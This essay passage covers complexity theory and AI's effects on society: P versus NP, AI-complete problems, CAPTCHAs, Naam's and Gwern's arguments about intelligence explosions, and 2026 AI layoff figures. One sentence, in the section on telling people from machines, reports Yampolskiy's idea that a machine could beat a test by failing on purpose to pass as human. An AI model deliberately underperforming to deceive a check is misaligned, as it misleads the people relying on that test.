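None of the 2026 results settles whether P equals NP. The new algorithm for 3-SAT still takes far longer than polynomial time, and VP ≠ VNP doesn't imply P ≠ NP.

In June 2026 Fortnow wrote that he didn't expect people or machines to prove in his lifetime that P and NP differ. Such a proof has to rule out every possible fast algorithm, however strange. His example is a rule for finding out whether a network of friends contains a large group who all know one another. The rule computes the network's eigenvalues, which are a list of numbers, and checks whether two of them at prime-numbered positions differ by more than a certain amount. This obviously doesn't work, but a proof has to exclude it and infinitely many other rules that make no apparent sense. Fortnow also complained that he couldn't get an AI to write a complete Lean proof of even a trivial fact about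 P. Four months later, the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis came with a complete Lean proof.

VP ≠ VNP is the kind of theorem Fortnow thought so difficult, because it rules out every method of a certain type, though not every fast algorithm. After it appeared, Aaronson wrote that for the first time he felt a proof that P and NP differ might not be far off. Such a proof would confirm what nearly all theorists already assume, and it would not stop any network that trains well today from training well.

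## What effects on society do authors expect?

People usually cite *AI-Complete* (2022) on how society would change if a machine could do everything that people do with their minds. It is a chapter by Ted Kwee-Bintoro and Noah Velez in Albert, Lin and colleagues' *Bridging Human Intelligence and Artificial Intelligence*. Kwee-Bintoro and Velez, who were both students at the University of North Texas, expected advanced AI to have lasting economic, social and ethical effects, some good and some bad.

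The chapter uses the term "AI-complete" only in its title. It is about the spread of AI in general, not what would follow from solving a particular problem. The closest it comes to that is a statement that replacing human labour completely would first take much more research on "fundamental hard AI problems".

### Jobs, fakes and lawsuits

Kwee-Bintoro and Velez cited a 2018 estimate that 14% of jobs in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, were highly automatable and that automation could greatly affect another 32%. They argued that in the near future AI should help workers, not replace them. Their evidence included a 2016 study of breast cancer detection in which AI alone had an error rate of 7.5%, a human alone 3.5%, and the two together 0.5%.

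Such partnerships between people and machines may not last. Gwern notes that by 2018 human partners no longer added anything to the best Go programs. A person helps only by catching the machine's mistakes, and a perfect solver for an AI-complete problem, in Yampolskiy's sense, would make very few.

Other effects in the chapter did not require anything close to AGI. By 2017 researchers could use sound recordings alone to make a high-quality video of Barack Obama speaking. In 2019 OpenAI delayed releasing the larger version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared that people would use it for disinformation.

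Kwee-Bintoro and Velez also asked who should pay when an AI causes harm. In their view, an agent can be liable only if it makes its own decisions, can tell right from wrong, and has rewards that encourage it to do right. They suggested letting AIs and people sue each other, as the law already allows with companies, because an AI would then avoid lawsuits that got in the way of its goals. This would work only if losing a lawsuit took away something the AI needed, such as money or computing time.

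The effects on work would arrive more suddenly if solving one AI-complete task also solved the others. The owner of the first perfect translation system would soon have systems that could do the work of lawyers, accountants and programmers, and most desk jobs would come under pressure at about the same time. Otherwise, the effects would come one occupation at a time, just as driverless taxis compete with drivers but not with translators.

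### Telling people from machines

In Yampolskiy's terms, a CAPTCHA is an AI problem because people must be able to solve it. If converting one AI problem into another were practical, a practical solver for any AI-complete problem could therefore pass every possible CAPTCHA, and websites would have no harder puzzle to switch to. So far, programs have defeated CAPTCHAs one type at a time, and most of those programs have been narrow.

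Yampolskiy hoped that proving problems AI-complete would lead to new ways of telling computers from people. He also considered tests for abilities that people without calculators don't have. A machine can defeat such a test by failing on purpose, and he expected this to be easy once somebody had compiled the limits and biases of the human mind. If neither kind of test works, websites have to ask for something other than ability, such as an identity document or a payment, which means honest visitors give up privacy or money.

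People have also built services that use human workers for tasks AI can't do. Yampolskiy lists Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which pays people for small tasks, and a cheque-cashing system whose staff compare customers' faces with stored photographs. Once machines can do such work, its buyers need fewer people. They also can't easily tell whether a person did it, which matters to researchers like Jones and Bergen, who recruit people online to study them.

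### A fast SAT solver would do different damage

A fast algorithm for NP-complete problems would threaten encryption. A computer can quickly check whether a guessed key unlocks a message, so a practical SAT algorithm could find the key. Banks, governments and messaging services would urgently need other ways to protect their data. The algorithm wouldn't threaten jobs, because it couldn't do work such as answering customers' letters.

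A machine that solved an AI-complete problem could answer the letter. That ability would not let it find the key, because people can't find it either. The machine might help cryptographers discover a flaw in a particular cipher, but that would not threaten every cipher at once.

The two kinds of problem overlap in the old distorted-text CAPTCHAs. If the program that draws the pictures is public, a SAT solver could search for the word and random distortions that produce a given picture, since a computer can check a guess by running the program. Street photographs aren't drawn by such a program, so picking out the squares with a bus would still require recognising buses.

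### Naam's ceiling

Some authors expect complexity to limit AI's effects on the world. In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, first published in 2014, Naam called a sudden takeoff in machine intelligence "almost certainly wrong". The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge had predicted such a takeoff in 1993. He expected a machine more intelligent than people to design a still more intelligent one in less time, and so on, until the human era ended.

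His reason is that the difficulty of interesting problems grows much faster than their size. A dollar buys trillions of times more computing power than in the 1950s, yet simulating molecules is still hard. Even the fastest approximate methods take time proportional to the square of the problem's size. By analogy, he supposed that designing a mind twice as intelligent might take four times the work.

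Naam originally concluded that an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design a new AI only 70% as intelligent as itself. This can't be right, since an AI that outperforms the team could at least repeat the team's work. Gwern adds that it could copy itself. In the updated version, Naam says that the new AI would be 40% more intelligent than the old one and the next 19% more, with later AIs levelling off at twice the first AI's intelligence.

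To correct the figures, let the team's intelligence be 1, and suppose that a mind of intelligence x can build one of intelligence y, where y² = 4x. The factor of 4 is chosen so that the team builds an AI of intelligence 2. That AI builds one of intelligence √8, or about 2.8, which is 41% more. The intelligence of successive AIs approaches 4, twice that of the first.

This ceiling exists only if every AI has the same time and computing power and starts its design from scratch. Suppose instead that each AI adds to the work already done, so that y² is four times the total work of the team and all the earlier AIs:

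| Builder | Each AI starts from scratch | Each AI adds to earlier work |
|---|---|---|
| Human team | 1 | 1 |
| First AI | 2 | 2 |
| Second AI | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| Third AI | 3.4 | 5.1 |
| Fourth AI | 3.7 | 6.8 |
| Tenth AI | 4.0 | 17.8 |

In the right-hand column, intelligence rises by nearly 2 each time, without levelling off or exploding. More computing power also helps. If ten times as much does ten times the work, the ceiling in the left-hand column rises from 4 to 40.

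Nobody knows whether the square is the right power. Hertling (2014), in *the singularity is still closer than it appears*, compared the question to estimating the number of alien civilisations, which requires combining several probabilities that nobody knows precisely. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* allows for an explosion, a one-off increase in the speed of progress, or gains that quickly fade. Even the one-off increase could be dangerous if AI's abilities then grew faster than safety research and society's ability to respond.

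Naam's best evidence against a sudden takeoff is the chip maker Intel, which uses tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design better processors, yet chips still take roughly as long to double in power as they did before. This doesn't suggest that the effects on society would be small, since decades of steady doubling put a computer in most people's pockets. Naam himself expected tremendous technological progress.

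### Do hard problems mean small effects?

Gwern builds a stronger argument out of Naam's, in order to attack it. In outline:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent has to solve are in hard complexity classes, such as the NP-hard problems.
2. Anyone can solve such tasks only at small sizes.
3. The best agent therefore solves only slightly larger problems than the others.
4. Solving a slightly larger problem brings only a slightly larger reward.
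5. Slightly larger rewards have only small long-term consequences.
6. An AI that becomes the best agent will therefore have only small long-term consequences.
7. If each AI has small consequences, so do all AIs together.
8. AI will therefore have only small long-term consequences.

Gwern accepts that the conclusion would follow from these premises, but considers every one of the first five questionable or false.

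The argument starts by treating worst-case hardness as hardness in practice. Quicksort, a common method for sorting lists, takes about n² steps on its worst inputs, yet it usually beats merge sort, which has a much better worst case. Gwern also quotes a report on a planning program that turned a satellite problem into a SAT formula with about 20 million variables and found a plan in 14.5 seconds, not counting the translation. Approximation helps too, because the last fraction of a percent often takes most of the computing.

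These two replies refute the claim that NP-hardness alone keeps an AI weak. They don't show that any particular problem is easy. A good cipher, for example, is hard to break on nearly every input. Nobody can tell from a complexity class whether designing a better AI is more like planning for satellites or breaking ciphers.

Gwern's reply about constant factors is weaker. Complexity theory ignores hardware speed, so Gwern argues that an AI with better chips and code could handle much larger problems than a rival, even though the same theorem limits both. That is true if the running time grows like n², since a thousandfold speed-up then allows inputs about 32 times longer. If it grows like 2ⁿ, the same speed-up adds only about ten to n.

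Gwern's reply about small advantages holds even when the problem really is hard. No one can play perfect chess, but a player only has to beat the opponent. Gwern gives the top program of 2016 a rating of 3358, against a peak of 2882 for Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest human player in history. The standard formula predicts that the program would score 94% against him. If that were its chance of winning each game, it would win a five-game match 99.8% of the time. A delivery company could gain a major advantage by removing the last 1–2% of inefficiency from its route planning, because shipping is one of its main costs and its profit margin is only a few percent. Small advantages are decisive wherever people compete, but elsewhere a slightly better answer may be only slightly more useful.

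The argument fails even if each individual AI has only small effects, because AIs can be copied. Producing a world champion at Go takes millions of children and at least fifteen years of training, whereas the owner of a Go program can copy it to another computer. Millions of machines with ordinary human ability could transform the economy even if none of them solved a larger problem than a person can. This reply also fits AGI in the usual sense best, since such a machine only has to match people.

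None of this proves that AI's effects will be large. It removes one reason for expecting them to be small.

### What the figures for 2026 show

Economists can now roughly measure some of AI's effects on work. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month, according to IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs Against 319,000 Data Centre Construction* (2026). The bank also estimated that building data centres had added 319,000 US construction jobs above the industry's trend since 2022. The two figures cover different periods and measure different things, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give AI's net effect on jobs.

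Layoff counts also depend on what employers choose to say. The consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas recorded 38,579 job cuts attributed to AI in May 2026, 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November. AI did not become less capable between May and October, so the drop must have another cause. The counts also miss companies that simply stop hiring. *Goldman Sachs Warns AI Is Cutting Jobs Beyond Silicon Valley* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports the bank's estimate that AI removes about 25,000 jobs a month from US employment growth by replacing workers and adds about 9,000 by helping them, a net loss of 16,000.

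Infobae's *Goldman Sachs contó 208.000 despidos en Estados Unidos que las empresas atribuyeron* (2026) reports on an OECD survey of more than 8,000 employers in 13 countries. In the past year, 11% of firms using AI had cut staff, compared with 12% of those not using it. Of the firms using AI, 39% had added staff, but they may have been growing anyway. Cuts linked to AI seem to fall more heavily on beginners. Among employers who said AI played some role in their cuts, 47% said inexperienced staff were hit harder, and 9% said the opposite.

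As reasoning gets cheaper, the bottleneck in science moves from having ideas to choosing and testing them. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) describes two early systems. Sakana AI's AI Scientist takes a software-only project from an idea to a draft paper and a simulated review, and Google's Co-Scientist has AI agents debate and rank biomedical hypotheses. Every model call and simulation still costs money, so these systems have to choose which ideas to pursue before laboratory work begins. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validating AI-generated ideas the biggest question for policymakers and science funders. Testing a biomedical hypothesis can take months of laboratory work, whereas a program can check a proposed solution to a SAT problem in one pass.

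The employment figures aren't enough to determine which task is responsible for job losses, or whether AGI is. An employer who blames AI for a layoff may mean a general model, a narrow telephone system, or a reorganisation that would have happened anyway. Infobae reports a Goldman Sachs finding that US call-centre employment is 39% below its trend, but a program that only answers calls could have caused that. Even very large job losses would therefore not prove that AGI had arrived. Because only about a quarter of US business establishments use AI, small losses wouldn't rule it out either.
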